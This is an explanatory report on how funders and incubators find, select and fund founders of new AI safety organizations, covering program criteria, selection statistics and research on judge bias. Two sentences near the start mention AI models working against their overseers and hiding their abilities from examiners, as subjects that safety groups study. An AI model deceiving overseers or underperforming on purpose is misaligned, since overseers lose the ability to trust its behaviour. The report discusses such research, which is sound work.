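# Identifying, Selecting and Matching Founders for New AI Safety Organizations

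## Who picks founders for AI safety organizations, and what they have to judge

An AI safety organization works mainly to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence does catastrophic harm, whether because people misuse it or because its developers cannot control it. There are several kinds. Redwood Research is a research group that studies how to use AI models safely even if the models are working against their overseers. METR is an evaluator that tests what new models can do. GovAI is a policy institute that produces research for governments and other decision-makers, and BlueDot Impact trains people who want to enter the field. Others are mission-driven companies, such as Goodfire, which sells tools for looking inside AI models.

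Among other dangerous industries, aviation has long had certification authorities and crash investigators, and finance has long had independent auditors. AI had almost nothing of the kind until recently. *About Project Tailwind* draws this comparison. On that page, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invites people to found the missing organizations. Several other funders and programs now issue similar invitations, and all of them have to decide who could found such an organization.

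The founder of an AI safety organization has to choose a problem, raise money, hire and manage staff, and change course when the first plan turns out to be wrong. Suppose two people want to build a test for whether an AI model hides its abilities from examiners. They need a theory of change, which is an account of how the test would make a catastrophe less likely. They also need a donor who believes that account and engineers willing to turn down a technology company's salary. If a large AI company publishes a better test eight months in, they must decide whether to improve on it, offer to audit the company's use of it, or drop the subject.

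### Why the choice is harder than in ordinary startups

Founders of ordinary companies face all of these tasks too, but if their customers stop paying, both they and the investors who picked them find out. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns applicants that a nonprofit has no growing revenue to show that its work is succeeding, and that even a for-profit's revenue may not track the impact that matters. AI safety organizations aim to prevent a catastrophe, and success at that is close to impossible to measure.

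Some people take this as a reason to prefer for-profit companies. Austin Chen, in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), argues that many for-profits get more feedback from reality because they must produce something people will buy. That feedback helps only when the buyer wants safety, and an AI company will also pay for things that make its models more capable but no safer.

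Experts also disagree about what would help. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) lists Trajectory Labs among the organizations that alumni of its programs have launched. Trajectory Labs builds safety evaluations for leading AI companies, along with reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks for training models). GovAI's staff present it as a success. Yet a commenter on Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) had predicted that encouraging young people to start organizations would by default produce sellers of "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments, and guessed that these would make things worse. The commenter did not mention Trajectory Labs, but someone who agreed with the commenter would score the same application very differently from someone who agreed with GovAI.

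Experts also disagree about who is good. Two well-informed people could not agree on whether selection was improving at MATS, a program that pairs newer AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Kidd, its co-director, reported that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that technical measures of its participants had risen steadily. The same commenter found it obvious that the median participant had become worse, and claimed that half of participants could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd thought this second claim was false. Part of the disagreement was over what to measure. Kidd pointed to mentor ratings, job placements and programming scores, while the commenter cared about understanding of the overall problem.

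On the commenter's view, a founder's judgment therefore matters more in AI safety than in the open market. If no customer will correct a bad plan, the founder has to. That seems right, but whoever selects founders then has to assess their judgment on questions that the selector may also get wrong.

### The four routes

Selectors find founders mainly through cohort incubators, short trials for existing pairs, direct recruitment, and open funding calls. These routes differ mostly in what selectors see before deciding.

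An incubator helps people form a team and start an organization, often before they have an idea. In a cohort incubator, staff admit a group of individuals and let partnerships form within it. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* (2024) describes a typical design. Staff first selected individuals based on their applications. Participants then worked online for weeks on joint projects, largely to find out whom they could work with. Each pair then decided whether to continue, and staff judged from the pair's work together whether it was good enough. Pairs who chose to continue and had staff approval spent January in London building their organization.

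Cohorts vary in size and in how far along the founders are. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes filling a 30-person, two-week program for would-be founders. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, offers six months of workspace and introductions to between three and six founding teams that have already decided what to build. That is closer to an accelerator, a fixed-length program that selects existing young ventures.

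BlueDot's *Incubator Week* is a short trial, mainly for pairs of friends or colleagues. They spend five days in San Francisco working on a real problem in AI safety, without leaving their jobs. If they want to continue, they pitch to BlueDot, whose staff can award up to $200,000 within two weeks. People who apply alone are admitted only by exception. The staff see less of each person than a cohort incubator would, but the pair already know things about each other that an application form can't show.

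In direct recruitment, the funder decides what should exist and then looks for somebody to build it. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* breaks this into three steps: scope a project that would fill a gap, headhunt a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money, reshaping the project around their strengths. The gaps include technology for verifying international AI treaties and software for blocking the theft of AI models. The Future of Life Foundation's *Founder Search and Recruitment Lead*, a job advertisement, set out a similar plan to create three to five organizations a year. It also admitted that the foundation lacked the expertise to know which ways of recruiting founders would work.

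Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) explains that headhunting takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and that the funder closed an open call to make room for it. The grants can be very large once the funder trusts a founder. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization under Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after first speaking with him. In cases like these, the funder relies almost entirely on the founder's past work.

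In an open funding call, anyone can propose a project, and the funder chooses among the applications. The funder can consider many more people this way but learns much less about each of them. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer, in grants mostly between $100,000 and $2 million. Astralis staff expected the first application to take under an hour. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind is a larger call of the same type.

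Some arrangements combine these routes. GovAI takes expressions of interest from anyone, as in an open call, but then employs the person it selects for a year, with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders, to work out what to build.

### Founding potential and research ability

*Research ability* is skill at choosing, carrying out and reporting research. *Founding potential* is how likely a person is to start and run an organization that achieves its purpose. The two are easy to confuse in AI safety because research leaves much more of a public record than running things does.

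Ana and Ben are two invented candidates. Ana has written four papers on detecting deception in language models, and other researchers build on them. She has never hired anyone. When her one assistant wrote poor code, she rewrote it at night and never told him. Ben has written one unremarkable paper. Before that, he built a hospital's data-security team from two people to fifteen, won its budget twice, and shut down its first big project when the nurses stopped using it. Ana would probably write the better paper next year, but Ben is more likely to have ten people working well together in two years.

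Ben may still not be the better founder. Founding potential includes achieving the organization's purpose, and Ben could run a happy, solvent team that works on the wrong problem for years without noticing, because revenue wouldn't fall. Ana is less likely to make that mistake. The choice also depends on the organization, since Ben's strengths matter a lot in a training program for 200 people but little in a group of three theorists.

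People in the field disagree about which candidates they should worry about losing. Kidd argues that the skeptical, risk-averse, theoretical mindset that leads people to take AI risk seriously tends not to come with the traits needed to win over investors and ship a first product, so the field repels people like Ben. The commenter replied that the best organizations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problem while running things, though even this was not "a great predictor". Kidd partly agreed, saying that founders of research organizations should often lead research papers themselves. Neither offered data beyond examples.

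MATS Research has useful terms for different kinds of research ability, which it used in a study based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A *Connector* opens new research directions. An *Iterator* runs experiments quickly within existing directions. An *Amplifier* helps other people get more done by managing projects and organizing. Ben is an Amplifier. Ana could be a Connector or an Iterator, depending on whether her papers started a line of work or extended one.

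The types describe researchers and the people around them, and they fit founders imperfectly. Connectors often found organizations, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* notes. In a comment on the MATS study, its author described the usual pattern as one Connector having a new agenda and everyone else joining to iterate on it. This pattern shows who has founded research groups so far, but not that Connectors are good at it, because nobody knows how the same groups would have done under someone else.

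### Measuring whether selection works

Testing whether someone is good at spotting founders requires four terms. An invented program with 200 applicants and 20 places can illustrate all four. Its scale is realistic, since Catalyze Impact (2025) reported over 200 applicants to its pilot, from which 11 organizations emerged.

The *base rate* is the share of all candidates who would succeed. If 20 of the 200 applicants would build an organization that achieves its purpose, the base rate is 10%, and a program that chose its 20 founders at random would get two successes on average.

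*Predictive validity* is the correlation between a score given at selection and later performance, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it ranks everyone perfectly. Suppose scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and the program admits the 20 highest scorers. With a validity of 0.3, it would get about four successes instead of two, and with 0.5, between six and seven.

*Range restriction* is the weakening of a measured correlation when only the selected candidates can be followed up. A score that correlates at 0.3 with later performance across all 200 applicants would show a correlation of only about 0.13 among the 20 admitted, because their scores are all high and differ little. With so few people, chance can easily shift the figure by 0.2 in either direction, so a useful score may look worthless.

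A *selection effect* is a difference in results caused by who was admitted rather than by what the program did. Suppose 50% of admitted founders raise money within a year, compared with 20% of rejected founders. If 45% of the admitted founders would have raised money without the program, the program accounts for 5 points of the 30-point gap and selection accounts for the other 25.

### The two errors

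Someone choosing founders can back the wrong person or reject the right one. In the hypothetical program, a selection score with a validity of 0.3 doubles the success rate, but about 16 of the 20 admitted founders still fail, and about 16 of the 20 applicants who would have succeeded are rejected.

Backing the wrong person wastes money and the time of everyone who joins. Catalyze Impact's original funding proposal, *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, lists ways this could happen. Co-founders might not get on, or the research plan might prove less useful than it looked. It also lists a less likely risk, that a new organization would end up speeding the development of more powerful AI. The people choosing founders will easily notice if a team falls apart, but they may not notice that a team's work is useless, and it can go on raising money for years.

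People who select founders almost never find out when they have rejected the right person. The applicant takes another job and the organization is never founded, so there is nothing to inspect. A few rejected applicants will found something anyway, and a diligent program could count them, but the count would miss everyone whom the rejection stopped from founding. This error can also happen without any misjudgment, as when keesbrinkmans turned away people he considered top talent because the sprint had run out of places. Direct recruitment doesn't even produce a list of rejected people, because those the headhunter never thought of did not apply.

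People who choose founders can learn the wrong lessons because some of their mistakes are easier to see than others. If an organization fails, colleagues will ask who approved its grant, but nobody asks about a rejected applicant who went into another field and might have been a good founder. Choosers who learn only from the mistakes they see will tend to become stricter, even where rejecting good founders does more harm than funding bad ones.

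## What founder programs say they look for

Many people read a program's application page, decide they don't fit and never apply. Programs therefore begin selecting founders by publishing their criteria, and these criteria differ considerably between programs. For example, someone with a cybersecurity background, a friend willing to cofound and no idea what to build could enter BlueDot's Incubator Week but not Constellation's current program.

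### What a founder should be able to do

When it proposed its pilot in 2023, Catalyze Impact hoped to attract at least eight researchers and eight generalist entrepreneurs, who would then pair up. Researchers needed a good academic or engineering record, a strong understanding of AI safety, an aptitude for managing research and a promising proposal for an organization. Generalists needed about two years of project management experience and strong problem-solving skills, and ideally had already started a successful company. Catalyze wanted everyone to be ambitiously altruistic, to share its values and to be easy to work with.

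With separate profiles, nobody has to be good at everything. Ana, the invented researcher who had never hired anyone, could apply as a researcher, and Ben, who built the hospital's data-security team, could apply as a generalist. Catalyze's staff expected people like Ana to be harder to find. They saw a medium chance of attracting fewer than seven suitable technical people with promising proposals, and a low chance of the same shortage among entrepreneurs. If Ryan Kidd is right that the field repels people like Ben, we would expect entrepreneurs to be harder to find. But Catalyze asked only the researchers to bring a proposal, which alone would reduce their number.

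Catalyze Impact relaxed these requirements in its call for the 2024–25 cohort. It added a third profile, the all-rounder, for people with some of each skill set. Technical applicants no longer needed an aptitude for managing research. Generalists could qualify with skills in finance, law or human resources, plus about as much knowledge of AI safety as a BlueDot introductory course provides. Staff also encouraged people to apply if they were unsure whether they met the criteria.

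Coefficient Giving casts the widest net with Project Tailwind, the open call it launched in September 2026. It is excited about people with any one of these strengths:

- strong technical ability
- experience building complex or security-critical systems
- deep research expertise in machine learning or a related field
- experience in auditing, assurance or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses)
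- experience founding or scaling companies, nonprofits, programs or events
- exceptional communication skills
- an excellent record of spotting talent

Under Coefficient Giving's criteria, someone who has only run large conferences could qualify, and so could a cryptographer who has never managed anyone. But it wants every founder to be ambitious, move quickly, put impact ruthlessly first and build excellent teams. A résumé is poor evidence of these required traits, though it is decent evidence of optional strengths such as event experience or technical skill.

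Seldon Labs, which runs a for-profit accelerator for AI security companies, sets a higher technical bar. In the funding proposal for its second batch, which ran from January to April 2026, Seldon planned to turn "technically strong, safety-motivated teams" into lasting companies. According to an AI-written summary on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, it sought highly technical founders, especially former employees of OpenAI or Anthropic and people with deep expertise in AI, cryptography, hardware or distributed systems. The summary did not mention management experience. Seldon's staff planned to help with the business side by advising founders on how to reach customers and by arranging early customer trials. This division of work makes sense if a good engineer can learn to sell in three months, which Seldon assumes in its proposal.

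Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit and venture capital firm, recruits at two levels. Its self-description in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* says it challenges "accomplished leaders" to work on the problems that advanced AI will bring. It also mentors less established people through MATS. For them, MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists strong technical skills, expertise in AI safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity, experience with a usable product, and a general understanding of business. Halcyon asks some MATS fellows for five or more years of experience in recruiting or operations, but those fellows help staff companies it has already backed.

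### Whether a founder needs an idea or a partner

BlueDot's applicants need a potential co-founder, work experience in or near a field such as AI safety or biosecurity, and readiness to leave their current jobs if the week goes well. They do not need an idea. BlueDot's staff expect to help each pair find a project, and they want the pair to know a field well enough to test and discard ideas quickly. Staff tell people without a co-founder that they have probably already met the right one, and suggest thinking back over past colleagues, collaborators and friends.

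Constellation has almost the reverse requirements. It considers solo founders on the same terms as teams and doesn't require founding experience. But founders must have a "tested thesis," meaning a plan they have already put to people who know the area, and a reason they are the right people to carry it out.

Constellation used to run an incubator that accepted people who had not yet settled on an idea. It now sends them to its Astra Fellowship, where a senior mentor helps them choose a direction. Its staff say that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, while founders with a plan but few hires and contacts have too little. The stricter rule is therefore based on where support is lacking, and isn't evidence that founders without an idea did badly.

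Catalyze falls between the two. Its pilot proposal required a research plan only from the technical participants, and its later call was open to anyone who had a preliminary plan or was willing to join someone else's. Catalyze intended to have staff pick out the promising applications first, and then have a panel of outside experts with diverse opinions judge the plans. A plan would need a clear path to impact, room to grow and the panel's approval.

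An outside panel can catch mistakes that a small staff would miss, but it reviews only the plans that the staff pass on, and unusual plans are the most likely to be rejected before then. A commenter on Catalyze's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program* warned against selecting for ideas that are easy to explain, and pointed out that the most natural measures of promise are the ones other funders already use. A program that relies on those measures may find it easier to get its organizations funded, but it will tend to choose work that isn't neglected. The commenter suggested putting a lot of effort into helping people with obscure ideas to clarify them.

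Coefficient Giving starts with a project when it headhunts. In its open call, Project Tailwind, it publishes a list of projects it would like to see, but also invites founders to pitch better ones.

### Who should not found, and what founders are paid

Coefficient Giving is unusual in advising some people against founding. It discourages anyone who isn't ready to commit considerable time for years. It also thinks some projects belong inside an existing organization, which may already have expertise, relationships or scarce resources that a new one would take years to acquire. It therefore strongly recommends that applicants first talk to people already working on the problem. Applicants who conclude that a new organization would be a mistake can request funding to start a team at an existing one.

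BlueDot approaches the same decision by asking what the founder would give up. Someone whose job does little good, or who is easy to replace, gives up relatively little by leaving. Someone already doing important work needs a stronger reason to leave, such as a serious problem that their current organization can't address.

The amount of funding varies enormously. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* connects new nonprofits with donors and describes early funding of around $50,000 to $300,000. Project Tailwind's funding starts near the top of that range. Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million for launching and growing an organization over 18 to 36 months. A founder whose work is going well can apply for the launch and growth funding after three months. Coefficient Giving's largest grants run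 from $20 million to more than $200 million.

Small first grants make selection easier because the funder can watch someone work before committing much. But Coefficient Giving is willing to give even the largest grants to a new organization if the founding team is "world-class."

Founders' pay also affects who applies. Catalyze Impact planned a stipend of $2,400 a month for its pilot. Its staff called this quite low and worried that senior people with mortgages and families needed more financial certainty. Low pay would deter committed people without savings as well as people who care little about the work. Coefficient Giving wants founders to pay themselves properly and tells anyone hesitating over salary to get in touch.

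The table compares the programs' published requirements.

| Program | Person or idea first | Solo or pair | Technical bar | Management bar | Money offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact, 2024–25 cohort | Person, with a rough plan or willingness to join one | Individuals, who pair up during the program | Research or engineering experience for the technical profile | Operational skills or founding experience for the generalist profile | Stipend on request; access to donors |
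| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | Either | Either | One of several possible strengths | Must be able to build a team; past experience optional | $200,000 to over $200 million |
| BlueDot, Incubator Week | Person | Pair, with rare exceptions | Knowledge of a relevant field | None stated | Up to $200,000 |
| Seldon Labs, second batch | Idea, within AI security | Either, but teams preferred | High | None stated | Investment of up to $500,000 |
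| MATS, Halcyon stream | Person, with rough ideas | Not stated | High | General understanding of business | Not stated |
| Constellation, Founders Residency | Idea | Either | None stated | None stated, but must be self-directed | None directly; introductions to funders giving $250,000 or more |

### Where the criteria conflict

Some of these differences arise because the programs serve founders at different stages. A pair could find an idea at BlueDot, test it for six months and then apply to Constellation. Other differences are harder to reconcile.

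Programs differ in emphasis on how firmly a founder should hold an opinion. Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to have strong views on how to reduce AI risk. Catalyze Impact wants a "scout mindset," by which it means seeking out opposing arguments and changing course when they are good. Halcyon looks for openness to pivoting and failure. A founder can have strong views and still revise them, but this is hard to judge in a short pitch meeting, where interviewers may disagree about whether someone who defends her plan against objections is determined or closed-minded.

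The choice also affects how much a program can influence its companies later. When asked what difference Seldon's first batch had made, co-founder Esben Kran gave a long list in the comments on Seldon Labs' proposal. He added that Seldon had changed the companies' strategic direction less, because the founders had strong, mostly good opinions of their own. A program that admits confident founders has fewer chances to correct a bad plan, so it needs to be surer of the plan at the start.

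The programs also differ on how much a founder must already care about AI safety. Catalyze Impact made shared values a requirement, partly to avoid launching organizations that would speed up the development of powerful AI. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving says it wants founders to "care more about solving big problems than making big profits," but none of the seven strengths it looks for involves previous work on AI safety. An outstanding security engineer who first took the risk seriously last month might therefore do well there but be rejected by Catalyze. Coefficient Giving's looser standard could let in a capable manager who builds the wrong thing, although every applicant must explain how the project would reduce catastrophic risk.

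For-profit programs also have to weigh founders' motives against their commercial prospects. Seldon's *Build the Future of AI Safety*, which appears to be an early application page, said reviewers would consider both impact on AI safety and commercial viability. These criteria can favor different applicants. A tool that makes AI agents more reliable has many potential buyers, while a tool for verifying treaties may have none until governments sign one. Seldon's later proposal lists companies drifting away from safety-critical problems as one of its most likely ways to fail.

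### What an application cannot show

Staff can check whether an applicant has published papers, managed a team or founded a company, but they can't check grit, altruism or openness to other views from a form. Applicants have also read the list of qualities the program wants. Asking for an example helps only a little, because anyone can describe a time they changed their mind, and a fluent writer may describe it better than someone who often changes their mind.

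Ana's form would show that she had supervised a research assistant, but not that she secretly rewrote his code. If she applied to Constellation, which asks for references, the assistant might mention that his work kept changing overnight, but only if she chose to list him. Catalyze and BlueDot could learn more by watching her work with a partner.

This matters because programs rely on some of these hidden qualities to prevent likely failures. Catalyze Impact's first defense against mismatched co-founders was to select people who were easy to work with. But candidates rarely describe themselves as difficult, and someone who is pleasant in an interview can still be hard to work with a few months later.

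Readiness to leave a job is another example. Applicants lose nothing by promising it, and BlueDot learns whether they meant it only when funding is available and they have to resign.

### Scouts, bounties and filters

Some of the strongest candidates may never respond to an advertisement. The funder Coefficient Giving says in *We want the world's top talent at the helm* that it expects many of its most promising leads to come from talent scouts, referrals, its own networking and events such as pitch days. It pays a bounty for successful referrals. One group it has in mind is people now working at leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by starting their own projects.

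Referrals can provide evidence that applications lack, because a former colleague may have seen the candidate miss a deadline, fire someone or admit a mistake. But people mostly refer people they know, and a scout's idea of a good founder may differ from the program's published criteria. BlueDot pays $2,000 for each referred person it accepts, whether or not that person builds anything. This gives referrers a reason to suggest people they expect BlueDot to accept, which helps BlueDot only if it accepts the right people.

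Software screens everyone else's submissions to Project Tailwind first. Coefficient Giving automatically rejects those that have nothing to do with catastrophic AI risk and those that its systems identify as AI-generated. The second filter probably saves staff from reading a lot of mass-produced text, but it is a poor test of founding potential, because a talented engineer who hates writing may well draft the form with a chatbot. If the software rejects her, she may never hear about it, because Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer everyone.

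A demanding call can also discourage good applicants. *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors* examines what happens when a program that supports new ventures makes its selection stricter. Esbri, a Swedish entrepreneurship research institute, summarizes two problems. Assessors relied heavily on applicants' past successes, which turned out to be partly luck. Newcomers with good ideas stopped applying because they thought they couldn't compete with the top applicants, while experienced teams submitted side projects they only half believed in. Project Tailwind's appeal for "exceptional founders" with strong track records could have a similar effect, even though its list of strengths is broad.

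### Stated and implicit criteria

A program may sincerely publish one set of criteria but choose by another. Comparing the applicants it accepted with those it rejected can reveal this. In *How Do Accelerators Select Startups*, Yin and Luo (2018) studied JFDI, a commercial program in Singapore that was the first seed accelerator in Southeast Asia. They scored applicants' profiles on 30 criteria, then looked for the criteria that distinguished the accepted companies from the rejected ones. The 30 criteria covered whether the product and its market were real, whether the company could win, and whether the venture was worth the effort.

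*The Selection Process and Criteria of Impact Accelerators* (2021) reports that JFDI chose 40 projects from 1,003 applications. Twelve of the 30 criteria mattered. Eight distinguished the companies that survived the first screening, and the other four distinguished the final winners. Two of the twelve concern the founders' backgrounds, namely their technical expertise and their experience with startups. A third is whether the team has a way of listening to customers. The other nine are about the product and its market, such as whether customers want it and can afford it.

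Criteria can shift between rounds because the early rounds have already screened for some of them. Suppose Catalyze rejected everyone with a poor understanding of AI safety in the first round. All the finalists would understand it well, so staff would have to choose among them by something else, perhaps how energetic they seemed in the interview. The published criterion would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain the final choice.

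JFDI's particular criteria don't transfer well to AI safety, where a policy institute may have no customers. But the AI safety programs, which write mostly about people, could still turn out to choose mostly on plans. Another reason for doubt is a study from Spain, described in *The Selection Process and Criteria of Impact Accelerators*, in which Mariño-Garrido, García-Pérez-de-Lema and Duréndez tested nine criteria at one accelerator. The only criteria without a significant link to selection were the founders' teamwork, communication and leadership skills. AI safety programs put a lot of weight on these skills, which are hard to see on paper.

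The 2021 paper also draws on interviews with managers at nine European accelerators for companies with social or environmental goals. Asked which of the 30 criteria could decide an application on its own, no manager named previous startup experience, although it was one of the twelve that mattered at JFDI. The paper suggests that these accelerators may be more open to inexperienced but motivated founders. That could be right, but the evidence from JFDI came from its decisions, while the evidence from the nine came from what managers said about themselves. They might favor experienced founders without realizing it. The same could be true of Constellation, which tells applicants that they need no founding experience.

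Yin and Luo studied a single accelerator, and their method can mislead. If founders with startup experience also interview better, experience will look important even when the interviewers ignored it. The method is still a much better check than reading an application page, and an AI safety program could copy it with little effort. Staff would score old applications against the published criteria, ideally without knowing who got in, and see which scores differed between accepted and rejected applicants in each round. Catalyze's pilot alone drew enough applicants to begin doing this.

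## How well judges' scores predict which ventures succeed

Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones shows only what a program chose. To find out whether it chose well, researchers need the judges' scores and, a few years later, the outcomes of all the applicants, including the rejected ones. AI safety programs have backed too few founders, too recently, for anyone to learn much this way. Business accelerators and competitions have longer records, and economists have compared their judges' choices with later results in the United States, Colombia, Nigeria and Ghana. The judges did better in some places than in others, but they couldn't reliably tell future successes from future failures in any of them.

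### What good judges could achieve

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program and 50 of them would succeed. The judges pass 60% of those 50, which is 30 people, and 10% of the other 950, which is 95 people. Of the 125 people they pass, 30, or 24%, would succeed.

These judges have raised the success rate from 5% to 24%, but three-quarters of the people they pass would still fail, because future failures outnumber future successes among applicants by 19 to 1 and even a low error rate lets many of them through. The judges have also rejected 875 people, 20 of whom would have succeeded. If they followed up 40 rejected applicants at random, they would have about a 40% chance of finding none of those 20.

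If a second round were as accurate as the first, about 28 people would remain and 18 of them would succeed. But it will be less accurate if it rewards the same qualities, such as fluent writing, because most of the 95 weak applicants who got through the first round will impress the judges again.

The judges in this example are also very accurate. If scores and later performance both followed bell curves, this accuracy would require a predictive validity of about 0.65. Researchers have measured validities closer to 0.2. At that level, judges who passed 125 people would find only about 11 of the 50 future successes, so about 9% of the people they passed would succeed.

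### How much judges disagree

*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses the selection records of an accelerator run by an unnamed American venture capital firm. Between 2017 and 2019, the firm received 9,068 applications from 7,004 startups, and its 24 judges gave more than 18,500 scores. It accepted 120 startups. Each typically received 12 weeks of training and $150,000 to $200,000 in exchange for a 3% to 7% stake.

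A junior employee first removed hopeless applications. The judges then scored the rest out of 100, based only on a long questionnaire and the startup's slides. They worked at home and were told not to discuss the applicants. A judge typically scored about 200 applications in two days, or one every six minutes if they worked ten hours a day. The highest-scoring startups had a 30-minute interview with all available judges, and the best of those had a second interview of 45 minutes. After each interview, the judges discussed the startup and then submitted separate scores.

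The judges disagreed widely when they scored applications. Scores for the same startup had a standard deviation of 17 points, and the median score was 53. If the harshest judge of each application had decided whether the firm held an interview, nearly half of the 120 startups it eventually funded might not have reached one.

The interviews also changed the ranking substantially. If the firm had funded the startups with the best average scores on their written applications, 94 of the 120 would not have been funded. A funder that relies on written applications alone may therefore choose mostly different people than one that also interviews, even if both use the same judges.

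### Affinity bias

Some of the disagreement came from affinity bias, judges' tendency to favor founders with backgrounds like their own. Fitzgerald and Ray compared the scores that different judges gave the same startup, adjusting for how generous each judge was overall. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or university gave scores 8–11% higher (about four to six points) at the paper stage. Having worked for the same employer made no difference.

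The bias was strongest when the judges had little other information. For startups without revenue, a shared trait added six to eight points, and for teams of first-time founders it added six to nine. For startups with revenue or experienced founders, it added almost nothing. Most new AI safety nonprofits would fall into the first two groups.

Fitzgerald and Ray think bias is a better explanation than inside knowledge, such as what a judge who studied at Ana's university may know about how demanding her degree was. After the first interview, judges who shared a trait with a founder lowered their high scores more than other judges did. Inside knowledge should not lose its value when the judge meets the founder. At the paper stage, these judges were also 17 percentage points less likely to explain their scores in writing, and when they did, they wrote relatively more about the team.

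The bias from shared traits mainly raised the scores for founders, rather than those for the product or market. Fitzgerald and Ray note that this firm gave the team less weight than other early-stage investors do, citing a study by Jang and Kaplan of an investor in the American Midwest. They suggest that this may help explain the firm's strong returns. That is speculation, but it should worry AI safety programs, because their published criteria are mostly about people.

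An earlier draft by Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make decisions?*, reported no systematic bias by the judges for or against all-female, all-Black or all-Hispanic teams. Judges' preferences for people like themselves can partly cancel out, but only if their backgrounds differ. In a field as small as AI safety, the judges may all have come through the same few fellowships and research groups. Nobody has tested whether these ties raise scores as a shared university does, and the result for shared employers is a reason not to assume they do.

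### Does discussion help?

After the interviews, shared traits no longer had a measurable effect on scores. Fitzgerald and Ray credit the group setting, in which judges heard each other's questions and had to defend their opinions. But the estimates are less precise at this stage. Sharing a founder's ethnicity added two points in the first interview, with a margin of error of about eight points, so a bias as large as the original one could have remained.

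A judge who scored an applicant ten points above colleagues on the written application scored the same applicant only about three points above them after the first interview. The judges may have learned from one another, or the outliers may have conformed to the majority.

To find out whether the interviews led to better choices, Fitzgerald and Ray compared 94 startups that the firm funded but would have rejected on paper scores with 88 that it rejected but would have funded on paper scores. The startups chosen after interviews were 14 percentage points less likely to have gone out of business. They had also completed more funding rounds, and their latest valuations were about a third higher, although only 119 startups had a known valuation. The difference in money raised was small, at roughly $40,000 for a startup that had raised $1 million. Together, the selection method and the year's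 cohort explained between 6% and 12% of the variation in these results.

Even these modest differences probably overstate the judges' skill. Only the startups in the first group had received the firm's money and training, which may have helped some of them survive. The comparison also can't show that discussion improved the choices, because the judges met the founders and discussed them with colleagues at the same stage. A program could separate the two effects by having judges score each founder right after the interview and again after the discussion.

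### Consensus and champions

A program can turn judges' scores into funding decisions with a *consensus rule*, which funds the applicants with the highest average scores, or a *champion rule*, under which one very enthusiastic judge is enough even if the others have doubts. Suppose three judges give one founder 70 each and give another founder 95, 55 and 45. The first founder ranks higher under the consensus rule, with an average of 70 compared with 65, but the second ranks higher under the champion rule because one judge gave them a 95.

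Most of the top 50 American venture capital funds use a champion rule for early investments, according to a survey that Fitzgerald and Ray cite. The reasoning is that the most successful startups are often outstanding in one way and flawed in another, and averaging judges' scores penalizes the flaws. A fund can afford many failures if one investment succeeds enormously.

The accelerator used a consensus rule. Fitzgerald and Ray worked out which startups it would have funded under a champion rule, which ranks startups by their highest single score after the second interview. This would have replaced 48 of the 120 picks. Those 48 were 11 percentage points less likely to have closed than the 63 startups that only the champion rule would have chosen. But among the startups with known valuations, the champion picks were worth about 46% more than the consensus picks.

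Only the consensus picks received the firm's help, which might explain why they survived more often but not why the champion picks had higher valuations without it. This somewhat strengthens the case for champions, though that case rests on only 79 startups and barely meets the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. A high score is also a weak stand-in for a champion, because a partner at a fund who insists on an investment risks their reputation, while a judge can give a high score without risking anything.

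The champion rule suits investors because a failed startup can cost them no more than they put in. An AI safety organization can also do harm if its work speeds up the development of dangerous AI. A funder that wants the benefits of champions should therefore consider why the other judges object. A champion could reasonably overrule judges who think a project is unlikely to work, but one person's enthusiasm shouldn't be enough to fund a project that the others think would do harm.

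### Separating picking from helping

González-Uribe and Reyes (2019), in *Identifying and Boosting “Gazelles”*, separated selection effects from the effects of the program itself at ValleE, an accelerator in Cali, Colombia. Gazelles are young firms that grow very fast. ValleE gave participants three months of training, advice and publicity, but no cash.

In 2015, ValleE's staff sent each of 135 promising applications to three judges, chosen at random from a pool of 50. Each judge read about eight business plans, none longer than two pages. The staff then admitted the 35 applicants with the highest average scores.

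Some judges were much more generous than others. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and averaged about 0.7. The most generous judge added 0.26 to a typical plan's score, and the strictest subtracted 0.28. With only three judges per plan, these differences often didn't cancel out. Suppose two plans both deserve 0.70. A plan whose judges add 0.10, 0.05 and nothing averages 0.75, while one whose judges subtract the same amounts averages 0.65 and may not be selected.

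González-Uribe and Reyes treated each score as the sum of the plan's quality, the judge's generosity and some noise:

score = quality of the plan + generosity of the judge + noise

Each plan had three judges and each judge scored several plans, which made it possible to estimate both the quality of each plan and the generosity of each judge. The estimate of quality is an adjusted score that removes the effect of being assigned generous or harsh judges.

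Judges were assigned at random, and the admission of strong applicants near the cutoff depended heavily on which panel they drew. An applicant whose adjusted score was better than three-quarters of the field had almost a 100% chance of admission with one of the most generous panels, but only a 3% chance with one of the strictest. The researchers could therefore measure how much the program itself helped by comparing applicants with similar adjusted scores who drew generous or strict panels.

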